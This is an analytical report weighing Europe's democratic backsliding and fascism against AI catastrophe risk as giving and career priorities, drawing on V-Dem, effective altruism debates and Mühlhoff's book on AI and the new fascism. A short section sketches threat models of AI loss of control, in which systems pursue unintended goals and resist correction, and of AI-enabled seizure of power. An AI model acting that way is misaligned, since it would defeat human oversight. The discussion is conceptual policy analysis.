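# Fascism and Democratic Backsliding in Europe Compared with AI Risk as a Priority

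## What is being compared, and how priorities are set

This report compares the threat to democracy in Europe with AI risk, as priorities for people there who want to help prevent a disaster. Far-right parties have gained votes and office in much of the continent, and several governments have weakened the courts, the press or the fairness of elections. AI risk here means the chance of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Commentators, researchers and philanthropists disagree about which danger should get money and effort first, and some think the two should be considered together.

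Most people face this question on a smaller scale, when they donate, choose a job or vote. A donor in Vienna with €1,000 to give can help pay for lawyers who defend journalists, or for research on keeping AI systems under human control. A law graduate in Brussels can apply to an organisation that monitors elections or to one working on AI rules. A voter has one ballot for every issue, and may find that the party with the strictest position on AI is not the party most likely to keep authoritarians out of government. Money and working years that go to one cause do not go to the other, so each of these people needs some way to compare the two causes.

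### Democracy and its decline

Much of the vocabulary for democratic decline comes from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries' democracy each year, largely from expert judgements. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines an electoral democracy as a country where elections are free, fair and recurring, all adults can vote, elected officials hold the real power, and speech, media and civil society are free enough for the contest to be reasonably even. Poland is an example. A liberal democracy meets these conditions and also has a legislature and courts that can restrain the government, equality before the law, and secure civil liberties. Denmark is among the highest scorers.

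Autocratization is any move away from democracy, wherever a country starts. When it happens in a democracy, political scientists call it democratic backsliding. Slovakia is a current case. Nord and colleagues report that in 2024 Robert Fico's government took direct control of law enforcement, closed the Special Prosecutor's Office and effectively took over the public broadcasters, but they still class the country as an electoral democracy. Democratic breakdown happens when a backsliding country stops being a democracy. Hungary was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, came to power in 2010. Since 2018, V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy, a regime whose multiparty elections fall short of free and fair. That classification runs to the end of 2025, before the Hungarian election of April 2026. Belarus was already an autocracy when its latest decline began, and it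 has since dropped into the lowest category, closed autocracy.

The boundaries between these categories are imprecise. V-Dem's researchers count a decline as an episode of autocratization only when small yearly falls add up to more than 0.1 on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy, so a slow decline can go on for years before it counts. For countries near the line between democracy and autocracy, the margin of error can be larger than the distance to the line. Moldova and North Macedonia are just above it, Albania and Bosnia and Herzegovina are just below, and any of them could belong on the other side.

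The definitions do not mention the far right. Nord and colleagues count Greece under a conservative prime minister as a case of decline, and they describe Mexico as a rare case in which the left drove the decline. Someone worried about backsliding may therefore have different countries in mind than someone worried about fascism.

### Why "fascism" is a disputed word

Fascism's boundaries are unclear in both place and time, and scholars disagree on whether to include Stalin, or dictators outside Europe such as Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana. Yet fascism looks easy to recognise, the American historian Robert Paxton wrote at the start of *The Five Stages of Fascism* (1998), from images of a demagogue before an ecstatic crowd, marching youths, and militants in uniform shirts beating members of a minority.

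Paxton later defined fascism in his book *The Anatomy of Fascism*, and a blog post by vmm918 (2013), *Recognizing Fascism*, reproduces the definition. He describes fascism as a form of political behaviour marked by an obsession with a community's decline, humiliation or victimhood, and by cults of unity, energy and purity that make up for them. A mass party of committed nationalist militants, working uneasily with traditional elites, gives up democratic liberties and uses violence without ethical or legal limits, in pursuit of "internal cleansing and external expansion". In the sentence before this definition, quoted in Goodreads' *The Anatomy of Fascism Quotes*, Paxton warned that it captures fascism no better than a snapshot captures a person.

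A party can dwell on national humiliation and still fall short of the definition because it lacks the militants, the violence and the plan of conquest. The Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde calls such parties the populist radical right. In ProMarket's *The Betrayal of Populism*, he gives the Austrian Freedom Party and the Italian League as examples and says that they combine nativism, authoritarianism and populism. Nativism is the belief that a state should belong to its native group and that outsiders threaten it. Authoritarianism here means a belief in strict order and severe punishment, which a person can hold without wanting a dictatorship. In a 2018 interview with the Estonian think tank ICDS, Mudde explained that populism sets a pure people against a corrupt elite, and that because this division is moral, compromise looks like corruption and opponents look illegitimate. Populism has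 so little content of its own that it can be combined with almost any ideology, including left-wing ones.

The term "far right" usually covers both the radical right, which accepts elections but opposes parts of liberal democracy such as minority rights and independent courts, and the extreme right, which rejects popular rule altogether. Fascism belongs to the extreme right.

Many voters of these parties hear "fascist" as an insult. They see themselves as democrats taking power back from an elite, which is how populist parties describe them. Scholars who avoid the word do so because it suggests militias and war, when the usual damage comes from elected majorities changing laws. Hause (2020) opens *Touchstone Texts*, a review of Paxton's book, by asking whether the term can be more than a smear in present-day politics. Other writers apply it to the present without hesitation, including the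 German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff, who connects it with AI. The choice of term affects the comparison with AI, because a fascist regime in Paxton's sense would be far worse than what has happened in Slovakia, and probably also far less likely. An argument that combines the probability of backsliding with the severity of fascism therefore overstates the danger.

### The kinds of AI risk

AI risk also covers several different events. Loss of control would mean that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and that people can no longer correct or stop them. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp summarise a view they do not share, that the extreme form of this ends in human extinction or subjugation. Misuse means that a system follows the instructions of a user who wants to do great harm, for instance by making a new weapon. Seizure of power means that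 a small group, perhaps a government or the leadership of a company, uses AI to take control of one or more states without the soldiers and officials whose consent rulers have always needed. The result is power concentration, in which very few people control a state, an economy or the world.

AI's present harms are a separate matter, and include surveillance, biased decisions about jobs or benefits, and false information during elections. Müller and Spielkamp, who write for the watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch, add the conditions of the workers who train AI systems and the effects of data centres on nearby communities. They also report that safeguards against election misinformation failed to protect regional candidates in Germany. These harms are already happening, so they don't need to be forecast, but few of them amount to catastrophe. Treating the near-certainty of biased software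 as evidence that extinction is likely would repeat the error described above.

### Now against later

Some forecasters expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, within years, so the choice may not be between politics today and AI in the distant future, as people often picture it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that his company knows how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Müller and Spielkamp quote his remark as an example of treating speculation as settled, and as head of the company he has an interest in the claim. But even a moderate chance that such forecasts are right makes AI a concern for the same period as the next few elections.

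The loss of a democracy can last for generations. Portugal lived under dictatorship from 1926 to 1974, and Franco ruled Spain from the end of its civil war in 1939 until his death in 1975. Nord and colleagues point out that autocratization in Russia and Türkiye has "finished" only in the sense that it succeeded in creating stable autocracies.

The far end of this scale is called lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as a regime, becomes very hard or impossible to reverse. The Iberian dictatorships lasted a long time but ended, and nobody yet knows whether AI could block the ways such regimes have ended so far. Lock-in also connects the political danger with existential risk, which covers human extinction and any permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A worldwide tyranny that could never fall would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it, but a single European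 country's slide into autocracy would not be one unless it set off something much larger.

### Ranking problems by what the next euro does

Much of the explicit comparison takes place inside effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find where money and work do the most good. Many of its members hold some form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Müller and Spielkamp define it more harshly, as the idea that such effects should dominate, so that reducing the odds of extinction takes priority over building a hospital. A large, certain benefit confined to the present can still come first under the first definition, but hardly ever under the second. Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter, but they object to multiplying a small, subjective probability by an almost endless number of future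 lives.

The movement's usual tool has three tests: importance, neglectedness and tractability. According to *ITN framework*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a research project that later became the funder Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The careers advisers at 80,000 Hours use that form, under the names scale, solvability and neglectedness. Written out, it is a product of three ratios:

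Good done per extra euro = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra euro)

Importance is the good done by solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more euro increases total resources, and it is high where little has been spent. Multiplying the three cancels the intermediate units and gives the good done per extra euro.

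An example with invented figures shows how the parts interact. It assumes that small increases work in proportion to large ones.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving all of it | 1,000 units | 100 units |
| Present yearly spending | €1 billion | €10 million |
| Share solved if spending doubles | 10% | 10% |
| Increase from an extra €1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share solved by that increase | 0.01% | 1% |
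| Good done by the extra €1 million | 0.1 units | 1 unit |

The total value of work on a problem is the good that all of it does together, while the marginal value is the good done by the next unit of money or work. A donor controls only the next unit. Work on a problem can have high total value but low marginal value because returns diminish. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money does less good. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* argues that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem, whether it costs ten million or a billion. On that assumption, if problem A is ten times as important as problem B but already has a hundred times the money, an extra million can do ten times as much good on B. Neither "extinction is worse than autocracy"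 nor "democracy already has many defenders" is therefore enough to decide where a donor's €1,000 should go.

*Against neglectedness*, a 2017 essay by the forum user Arepo, objects that once the units cancel, the formula only restates the quantity people wanted to know. It also objects that the formula breaks down for a problem nobody works on, since any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. The cancelling is not a serious problem, because people split a quantity into parts that are easier to estimate, though an error in any part carries into the answer. Arepo's point about "clustered value" is more serious. Some work, such as eliminating a disease, achieves almost nothing until the last piece is in place, so early money no longer does more good than late money. Work against fascism and AI risk partly fits this pattern. A coalition that falls one seat short of keeping an authoritarian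 party out of office may have achieved little, and so may a safety technique that fails on the one occasion when it matters. 80,000 Hours handles such cases by expected value, counting a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction, which works if someone can estimate the chance.

Two other difficulties affect this comparison. To compare unlike problems, 80,000 Hours needs exchange rates between kinds of good, and its scoring table treats a one per cent cut in the risk of extinction as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. The organisation calls these trade-offs extremely uncertain and sensitive to a person's values. The table has columns for extinction risk or the value of the future, economic output, the incomes of the poor, and health, but none for political freedom, so anyone who wants to score the defence of democracy must first convert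 its value into one of the others. The result also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. Narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, as malaria does against "global health", so it would be unfair to compare "democracy in Europe" with one promising line of AI research.

80,000 Hours is cautious about its results. Two points on its scale represent a tenfold difference, and it treats a gap of three points or less, up to about thirtyfold, as a close call. A person's fit for the work can add as many as four points, a factor of a hundred, which is enough to reverse many rankings for a job-seeker but matters less to a donor. A large group should probably spread its members over several problems, although one person can take on only one or two.

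### The four positions

People who put the defence of democracy first argue that the damage has already begun and that societies need working democracies to deal with any other danger, including AI. Supporters of the distraction hypothesis say that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from current harms, and some add that it gives cover to a new authoritarianism. Those who put AI risk first answer that an AI catastrophe could be larger and more permanent than the fall of any one democracy, and that far fewer people are working to prevent it. A fourth group rejects the choice, arguing that AI could help a few people seize power and keep it, and that governments without democratic checks would be more likely to use AI this way.

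## The case for putting the defence of democracy first

The political scientists Fieschi and Mudde (2026), in *Is the Radical-Right Threat Existential or Overstated?*, disagree about how serious the danger to European democracy is. Catherine Fieschi, a visiting scholar at the think tank Carnegie Europe, calls it existential. In her account, the radical right first destroys trust in courts, journalists and elections, and then citizens' trust in one another, just when Europe needs cohesion to withstand Russia. Cas Mudde considers the far right the most serious threat to liberal democracy today, but he does not think it is existential everywhere and believes that comparisons with historical fascism overstate the danger. He adds that far-right parties do not represent a majority of the population in any country, and that they can weaken democracy only when powerful people in the establishment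 help them or stay silent. By "existential" both writers mean a threat to the survival of liberal democracy, not of humanity. They compare the far right with dangers such as Islamic State and Russia, but do not discuss AI.

Some European writers discuss AI and the state of democracy together. At Stanford University, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman said that democracy was faltering while a revolutionary technology threatened "our very existence". In New Statesman's *Rutger Bregman* (2026), he calls the Trump phenomenon fascism. In Tech Policy Press' *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*, Paul Nemitz, a former European Commission official, discusses how to protect democracy. In a book from FEPS (2026), a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, he and Matthias Pfeffer accept that nobody can rule out AGI. The French political scientist Mhalla (2026), in *WHAT IF THE FUTURE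 DOES NOT NEED YOU ?*, calls the alarm over AI collective hysteria. She asks what it has in common with the rise of nationalist parties and suspects that the two are connected. These are reasons to think about both dangers, but they do not settle which one a donor should fund first.

Some effective altruists do rank their causes. *How To Safeguard Democracy* (Evelyn H., 2026) gives one of the fuller arguments for democracy as a cause. Evelyn H. is a German activist who studied political science and founded the Initiative for Safeguarding Democracy with others from EA and the related rationalist community. The young group discusses and develops strategies for protecting democracies. In a reply to Alene, in *Half the World Is Trying to Promote Democracy; Shouldn't EAs Help Animals?*, she wrote that the risk of democratic collapse now seems so severe that she puts democracy above other causes,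 and that she plans to turn back towards animal welfare once democracies stabilise. Her reply compares democracy only with animal welfare, so it ranks democracy above AI only by implication.

### Democracy as a precondition

Free societies make it possible to work on almost any other problem. Evelyn H. points out that EA depends on academic freedom and on freedom of speech, association and movement. AI safety depends on them too, because a researcher who discovers that a government's new AI system is dangerous needs to be able to publish the finding, organise with others and go to court. An animal rights activist from Uganda told Evelyn H. that campaigners there must word their demands very carefully to avoid attracting the state's attention.

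Ranking the defence of democracy first requires further premises. Democracy must be at real risk, its breakdown must seriously damage the other work, and extra effort must lower the risk enough to justify taking money and people from that work.

Autocracies can regulate AI. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, so one pro-democracy campaigner exaggerated in writing on the Effective Altruism Forum that there is no AI risk mitigation at all without democracy and individual freedoms. But autocracies suppress independent criticism of such rules and of the government's own use of AI.

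If democracy broke down in one European country, the people driven out could still move to others. Under pressure from Viktor Orbán's government, the Central European University moved most of its teaching from Budapest to Vienna in 2019. The move was costly, but the university survived. A commenter called Matrice, replying to Alene, imagines all world powers becoming repressive autocracies. Researchers would then have nowhere to go.

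Alene, an American animal advocate, mentions in passing that elected legislatures in several American states keep passing laws against undercover investigations of factory farms, and courts keep striking them down because the constitution protects free speech. Campaigners there are free to investigate because judges overrule elected majorities. Other causes may therefore depend most on the liberal part of liberal democracy. If so, a donor who accepts the precondition argument has more reason to fund the defence of courts and the press than a campaign to raise turnout.

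Tobias Häberli, who took part in the same discussion, objects that a precondition is not automatically a priority. People also need food, water, infrastructure and the internet before they can do good in other ways, but that alone does not put any of these at the top of EA's list. His logic is right, but food does become the first priority during a famine, so the comparison leaves open whether democracy is now in comparable trouble.

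Häberli doubts that defending democracy should come first. He argues that losing democracy would be terrible, but that it would have been about as terrible ten years ago, so only a rise in its probability could justify changing priorities. He expects that the probability is still relatively small, though he is uncertain. He also considers democracy one of the least neglected causes, and sees little reason to expect many easy gains after decades and centuries of interest in making democracies stable. He allows that extra effort may currently achieve more in the United States, and notes that companies will build most advanced AI there.

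A calculation with invented figures shows how much the case depends on what a donor wants to protect. Suppose a €1 million grant lowers the chance of democratic breakdown in one country by 1 in 10,000, and a breakdown would destroy half the value of other good work there.

| Work that depends on democracy | Value per year | Expected value that the grant protects per year | Years of autocracy needed for the grant to pay for itself |
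|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research only | €100 million | €5,000 | 200 |
| All charities, universities and newspapers | €10 billion | €500,000 | 2 |

The middle figures come from multiplying the yearly value by one half and by 1/10,000. On these numbers, defending democracy is a poor way to protect AI safety research alone, but a good one when everything else it protects is counted too. The table leaves out the value of freedom to the people who have it, which would strengthen the case for defending democracy. The figures also depend on the assumption that €1 million can buy a reduction of 1 in 10,000, which Häberli's doubts about easy gains call into question.

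In *Safeguarding liberal democracy*, 80,000 Hours accepts much of the reasoning for putting the defence of democracy first, but does not rank it first. It writes that liberal democracies seem better for intellectual progress and economic growth than the alternatives so far, and perhaps for peace. It recommends the cause only "sometimes", and tells readers that they might do even more good working on one of the top-priority problems.

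### Acting while resistance is still cheap

Evelyn H. argues that people should defend a democracy before an autocrat comes to power, because resistance gets harder and more dangerous over time. In her account, would-be autocrats begin by raising the political temperature, so that supporters grow bolder and critics fall silent, sometimes before any policy has changed. Then they use existing laws and offices to move public money from opponents to allies, replace officials they consider disloyal, and start court cases that drain their critics' time and money even if the critics win. Once the courts can no longer restrain them, they change the rules, such as the electoral law or the grounds for revoking citizenship.

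Each step of democratic backsliding removes some of the means of resisting the next. A civil rights group that could have sued in the first year may later have no funding, and there may be no independent judge to hear the case. Several years of delay can therefore do more harm than the same delay in an ordinary political campaign.

The Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, won 43.8% of the vote in the eastern German state of Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September 2026 and narrowly missed a majority, according to SIN's *The 'far right's' influence in Europe* (2026). In the discussion under *How To Safeguard Democracy*, one participant calls German democracy as a whole still quite stable, but would give priority to the east because right-wing extremists could become dominant there. Another commenter says that Europeans are lucky because they need to conserve their system and do not yet have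 to fight authoritarianism. This view is compatible with the case for acting now, which holds that democracy is easiest to defend while it is still stable.

It is hard to know when to begin, however. A landscape builder from Toronto raised this problem on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, after attending an EA conference in San Francisco. There the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about existential risk, had compared AGI to a mountain with its peak above the clouds. People can clearly identify the peak from far away, but the fog thickens gradually as they climb, and nobody can say which step took them into it.

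The Toronto writer thinks authoritarianism and fascism work the same way. The words seem clear in history books, but people living through the change see a series of small steps, each open to dispute. Someone who waits until the label obviously fits will act late. The writer therefore asks readers to name in advance a specific, observable event that would make them move time, attention or money to the problem, and then to think about which of their skills would help.

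This is good advice even for someone who rejects the conclusion, because it makes it harder to keep adjusting to each new step. But its value depends heavily on the event chosen. The writer took up anti-fascist work after seeing a police officer hit an elderly woman in the face with a bicycle's handle while clearing a path through counter-protesters for an anti-immigration march. Such an act is serious, but it is weak evidence about whether a country will stay a democracy. A donor in Vienna might do better to choose an event closer to the working of the state, and decide to move half of her giving if a government ignored a constitutional court's ruling or postponed an election without good reason.

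Ord originally made his comparison about AI, and the reasoning applies there at least as well. Nobody can predict the exact day on which AI systems will become too capable to control, and safety rules may be easier to introduce before companies and governments depend on the systems. People could also choose in advance an event that would make them move money to AI safety. A closing window is therefore a reason to start early on both problems, and ranking them would require estimating which window closes sooner. The Toronto writer gives no such estimate and says explicitly that the post is not a call to stop working on AI. The writer asks EA to discuss authoritarianism as seriously as its other pressing risks.

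Evelyn H. warns that drastic measures can weaken democracy if people resort to them too early. For most situations, she suggests milder measures: peaceful protest, lawsuits against unlawful decisions, donations to watchdogs and journalists, and alliances across political camps. Most of these also benefit a healthy democracy, so a false alarm would waste less effort. Mudde similarly advises defenders to put at least as much energy into strengthening democracy as into weakening the far right.

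### Could a new autocracy become permanent?

If a new autocracy could lock itself in, longtermists would also have reason to defend democracy. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, the philosophers Schmidt and Barrett (2023) provide a theoretical basis for this by arguing for institutional longtermism, the view that people who evaluate institutions should often give significant weight to their expected long-term effects.

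Their first reason is the size of states, which command huge budgets and hold a legal monopoly on force. Good institutions also help with almost any large problem, from pandemics to international crises, while bad ones make most problems harder to handle. Institutions also tend to last. The constitution of the United States still constrains decisions there, and many former colonies still struggle with institutions that colonizers installed. New technology could make some institutions even harder to remove. Schmidt and Barrett cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who fears that AI-driven surveillance and life extension might let dictators hold on to power for a very long time. Surveillance would help a dictator find opponents before they could organise, and life extension would postpone the succession, which is often a dangerous moment for a dictatorship.

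Longtermism favours good institutions in general, so connecting it with democracy takes evidence. Schmidt and Barrett point to research in which democracies have better human rights records and go to war less, especially with each other. But elections make politicians think about the next few years, and future people cannot vote. Authoritarian governments have a poor environmental record, though some writers have proposed them as an answer to the climate crisis. Schmidt and Barrett know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy. Wealth might explain part of that, since rich countries are more often democratic and can more easily afford to plan ahead. Schmidt and Barrett conclude that longtermism is more likely to strengthen the practical case for democracy than to weaken it.

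Their paper also gives a reason to favour democracy over preventing extinction. The argument that preventing extinction has enormous value over millions of years relies on two disputed assumptions. One is that a future with more happy lives is better. The other is that the yearly risk of extinction will fall to a very low level after the next century or so. Otherwise, something else would soon destroy the people we had saved. The value of better institutions over the next few thousand years does not depend on the first assumption, and it depends less on the second. Someone who doubts both can still care a great deal whether Europeans live under a dictatorship in 2300.

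But Schmidt and Barrett do not tell donors to put democracy first. In a footnote, they say they are not suggesting that individual longtermists should work on institutions rather than another priority. They also list AI among the pressing risks that new institutions should combat.

A reply to the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum goes much further. Its author believes that humanity is quickly nearing a point after which nobody could overthrow totalitarian states. One reason is that democracies have stopped putting pressure on each other. When the far-right Freedom Party entered Austria's government in 2000, the other 14 members of the EU announced diplomatic sanctions, but when the party returned to government in 2017, they accepted this in silence. The author adds that most past waves of democratization followed upheavals such as the Second World War and the fall of the Soviet Union,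 in which the democratic side was at least as strong as its opponents. In a new conflict like these, the democracies might be weaker, especially if the United States continues on its present course.

Surveillance would then prevent revolt. The author says that China operates an estimated 700 million cameras, most of them with facial recognition, and has faced nothing like an insurrection for 36 years. After 1815 the great powers of Europe agreed to help each other against revolutions, but their system failed within a few decades. The author asks readers to imagine what that system could have achieved with China's cameras and a monopoly on disinformation.

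None of this establishes that a point of no return is near. Austria stayed a democracy after both times the Freedom Party entered government, and the second coalition collapsed after about a year and a half. The Chinese Communist Party had ruled for more than half a century before facial recognition became common, so that technology cannot explain most of its long rule. The agreement of 1815 shows that autocrats can cooperate, but also that their cooperation can fail. The argument is strongest as a warning that the usual ways out of autocracy might not work in future. Historical data on recoveries cannot fully settle whether they will, because no regime in those data had today's technology.

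The warning relies heavily on AI, however. Human guards could never watch 700 million video feeds, and picking out one face among them takes software. If AI turns a forty-year dictatorship into a permanent one, a donor who fears permanent dictatorship can try to stop the autocrat from winning power or try to keep the technology out of his hands, for example by supporting limits on police use of facial recognition. The second approach is part of AI governance, so the risk of permanent dictatorship is a stronger argument that the two problems belong together than that democracy should come first.

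### Harm to people now

Autocratization hurts some people long before it changes life for most of the population. Evelyn H. writes that early repression is often selective, and that in Western countries it frequently falls on religious and ethnic minorities, queer people, undocumented migrants, dissidents and journalists. People who depend on public services are also at risk. A trans person may lose access to hormones, and a disabled person may lose the support that pays the rent. Hostile politics can also encourage private citizens to attack these groups before the government acts against them.

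This argument doesn't depend on predicting that a democracy will collapse. Mudde maintains that every far-right government undermines independent institutions and minority rights, so on his view the harm begins once such a party governs. It may begin before then. The Irish Times' *Europe is safe from fascism, but far-right parties pose other dangers* (2026) rejects the fear of fascism but warns that Spain's Vox, France's National Rally and the AfD could change the terms of debate and eventually policy.

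People still disagree about which harms to attribute to fascism. One commenter on the Toronto writer's post argued that mass deportation is a separate question from fascism as long as the government enforces ordinary immigration law with proper safeguards, but thought that even a few deportations could count as fascist if the government used them to frighten critics into silence. A deported migrant loses her home in either case, so a donor who wants to help her has a reason to act whether or not the policy is fascist. But the donor's cause is then the protection of migrants, and only some of that work also defends democracy.

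Some people are almost certain to suffer, which makes it easier to check whether help reaches them and works, although a donor still wouldn't know how many will suffer, how badly, or how much her money would help. Evelyn H. suggests legal support, financial help for people who lose their jobs or benefits, emergency accommodation and, in the worst case, relocation abroad. A donor in Vienna could put €1,000 towards a journalist's legal costs and see the result, while she might never learn whether the same sum had made an AI catastrophe less likely.

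This argument may be enough to put democracy first for someone who gives most weight to people alive today and distrusts small probabilities. It is less decisive for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly likely within a decade or two, because the catastrophe would also kill minorities, migrants and dissidents, the people the argument is meant to protect.

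## The case that talk of AI catastrophe hides a present authoritarian threat

Some critics of the technology industry think that belief in a coming AI catastrophe already helps authoritarians. They think the danger lies in who owns AI and how those owners use it today, and that stories about extinction or salvation keep the public from looking closely at the owners.

The best-known version of this argument in Europe is a short German paperback, *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus* ("Artificial Intelligence and the New Fascism"), by Rainer Mühlhoff, a mathematician and philosopher who teaches AI ethics at the University of Osnabrück. It came out in July 2025 and won the Friedrich Ebert Foundation's prize for political books in 2026. By November 2026 it had spent 50 weeks on the bestseller list of *Der Spiegel*, according to Mühlhoff's *New Book “AI and the New Fascism” (Reclam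 Verlag)*.

### Mühlhoff's argument

Mühlhoff starts from the view that AI is essentially a technology for gathering, securing and exercising power and control (quoted in Walli, 2025, *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus*, a review with the same title as his book). He uses the word "localism" for what he considers the mistaken impression that a chatbot's intelligence sits inside one machine, when it depends on data centres and human trainers all over the world. According to Kremers (2026), in *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt*, Mühlhoff thinks this mistake leads people in the industry to credit AI with almost magical powers, for good or for evil. The optimists and the prophets of doom therefore make the same mistake. apabiz (2026), an anti-fascist archive in Berlin, quotes him describing the resulting debate as a "shrill interplay" of visions of extinction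 and fantasies of salvation.

In *The New Fascism Is Here*, an essay first published in German in February 2025, Mühlhoff names three characteristics of fascists. They try to destroy the rule of law and parliamentary democracy, whereas other parties compete within them. They are personally inclined to violence and malice, because they see life as a struggle in which the strong may strip others of their rights. And they use the latest technology as an instrument of power, often together with industry, as the Nazis did with IBM's punch cards. Glösel (2026), introducing an interview with Mühlhoff in *Tech-Konzerne liefern autoritären Staaten die KI zur Überwachung ihrer Bürger*, describes the new fascism as more a process than an ideology.

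Paxton's definition of fascism includes a mass party of militants and a drive for expansion. Mühlhoff's requires neither, so he can recognise fascism earlier, but his definition also covers more cases.

In the essay, Mühlhoff argues that two recent changes turned Donald Trump's movement into fascism. The first is support from business. Silicon Valley hardly backed Trump in 2022, but by early 2025 many of its executives had found they could profit from him. Mühlhoff names Elon Musk and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen as long-standing hardliners, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as a more recent supporter. The second change is access to the machinery of government. Within weeks of the inauguration, Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had gained access to the federal personnel office's computers and the Treasury's payment system. Mühlhoff's argument agrees with Mudde's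 observation that the far right can damage democracy only when powerful people help it or stay silent.

Mühlhoff also writes that these men have spent decades spreading a shared ideology of racism, social Darwinism and eugenics, disguised as longtermism, effective altruism and transhumanism, the project of improving human bodies and minds with technology. In the book he groups these schools with several related ones under the acronym TESCREAL, coined by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus*, another review with the book's title, Mokre explains that all of these schools focus on AGI. Rationalists stress its dangers, longtermists its supposed inevitability, and transhumanists its possibilities.

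If a life in a thousand years counts as much as a life today, and settling the galaxy would create vastly more lives, then almost any injustice, including authoritarian rule, seems permissible if it brings that future closer. Longtermists who think rights limit what anyone may do for the future would reject this inference. But some admirers of Silicon Valley already want a state without equal rights. The American writer Curtis Yarvin, a leading figure of the neoreactionary movement or "Dark Enlightenment", proposes a "CEO monarchy", in which a chief executive runs the country like a firm. Shareholders would vote, and everyone else would be a customer. Walli lists Thiel and Vice President JD Vance among Yarvin's admirers.

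### Automated administration as an instrument of rule

The final step concerns what such people could do with a government's computers. Mokre describes Mühlhoff's distinction between deciding a case and betting on it. When an official withdraws someone's unemployment benefit, the law requires reasons connected with that person's conduct, and she can challenge them. An automated system can instead assign her a probability calculated from how people with similar data behaved, which Mühlhoff calls a *Fallwette*, or "case bet". She may lose her benefit without having done anything, and she may find it hard to appeal because the decision rests on no claim about her own actions that she could disprove.

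Even an accurate system can flag many innocent people. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 claimants cheat, and that a system flags 90% of the cheats and 5% of the honest claimants. It will flag 900 cheats and 4,950 honest people, so about 85% of the people it flags will be innocent.

In his essay, Mühlhoff says that AI differs from punch cards because it can predict. The Nazis could sort people by what the state had recorded about them, while AI can estimate what people never disclosed, such as their political beliefs, sexual orientation or illnesses. An authority could then refuse someone entry or search their home because of such an estimate. In *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie* (2026), his announcement of a Swiss television interview, he still calls AI a technology for sorting people. Tech Policy Press' *Anatomy of an AI Coup* makes a similar argument about DOGE, that treating government as merely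 the production of services and then automating it removes the debate through which a democracy decides what to produce.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system for childcare benefits, with nationality as one of its factors, and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021. The case supports Mühlhoff's account of how the tool works, but it also shows that such a system can exist without a fascist government or the ideologues he describes. He fears the same tool in a country where nobody can force a government to resign.

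### Musk, the AfD and other European evidence

Most of Mühlhoff's evidence is American, so its relevance to Europe depends on a few connections. The clearest is Musk's support for the AfD. On 20 December 2024 he wrote on X, his social network, that only the AfD could save Germany. The newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* then published his article supporting the party. In January he hosted a live conversation with its candidate for chancellor, Alice Weidel, and spoke by video at its campaign launch in Halle. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an opinion piece in the Berlin daily taz, states that most Germans have since agreed that parts of the technology elite are dangerous. A member of Mühlhoff's research group co-wrote it, so it is not independent support for his thesis.

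The AfD won 20.8% of the vote in February 2025, within a few points of where it polled before Musk endorsed it. His help probably did not change the result by much. It matters more as a sign of what the owner of a large social network and an AI company is willing to do.

The taz piece also recalls that Timotheus Höttges, the head of Deutsche Telekom, said that Europe needed a DOGE of its own. This was a call for leaner administration and doesn't prove sympathy with the far right, although the piece raises the concern that Europeans are copying an attitude as well as a technology. A more concrete example is the use of data-analysis software from Palantir, the American company Thiel co-founded, by police forces in several German states. In *A New Operating System of the State*, Mühlhoff (2026) summarises an article he wrote with Hannah Ruschemeier. They argue that Palantir's platforms influence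 what information officials see and how authorities produce knowledge, so that a private firm can gradually weaken the separation of powers and public accountability. German courts have so far kept some control. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the laws allowing automated police analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional in their existing form.

### What the reviewers dispute

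Reviewers who share many of Mühlhoff's worries still find his definition of fascism too broad. Mokre argues that it cannot separate fascists from the rest of the right, or even the right from the left. Democratic governments also use technology to exercise power, and the police use violence in every state. Near the end of the book, Mühlhoff goes further and describes fascism as a character disposition and its political effects. Mokre objects that this leaves out economic interests and class. Walli finds the research on fascism missing from the book, including Hannah Arendt's work on totalitarian power and Roger Griffin's on the longing for national rebirth. But he praises the book for addressing technology, which he thinks earlier theories neglected.

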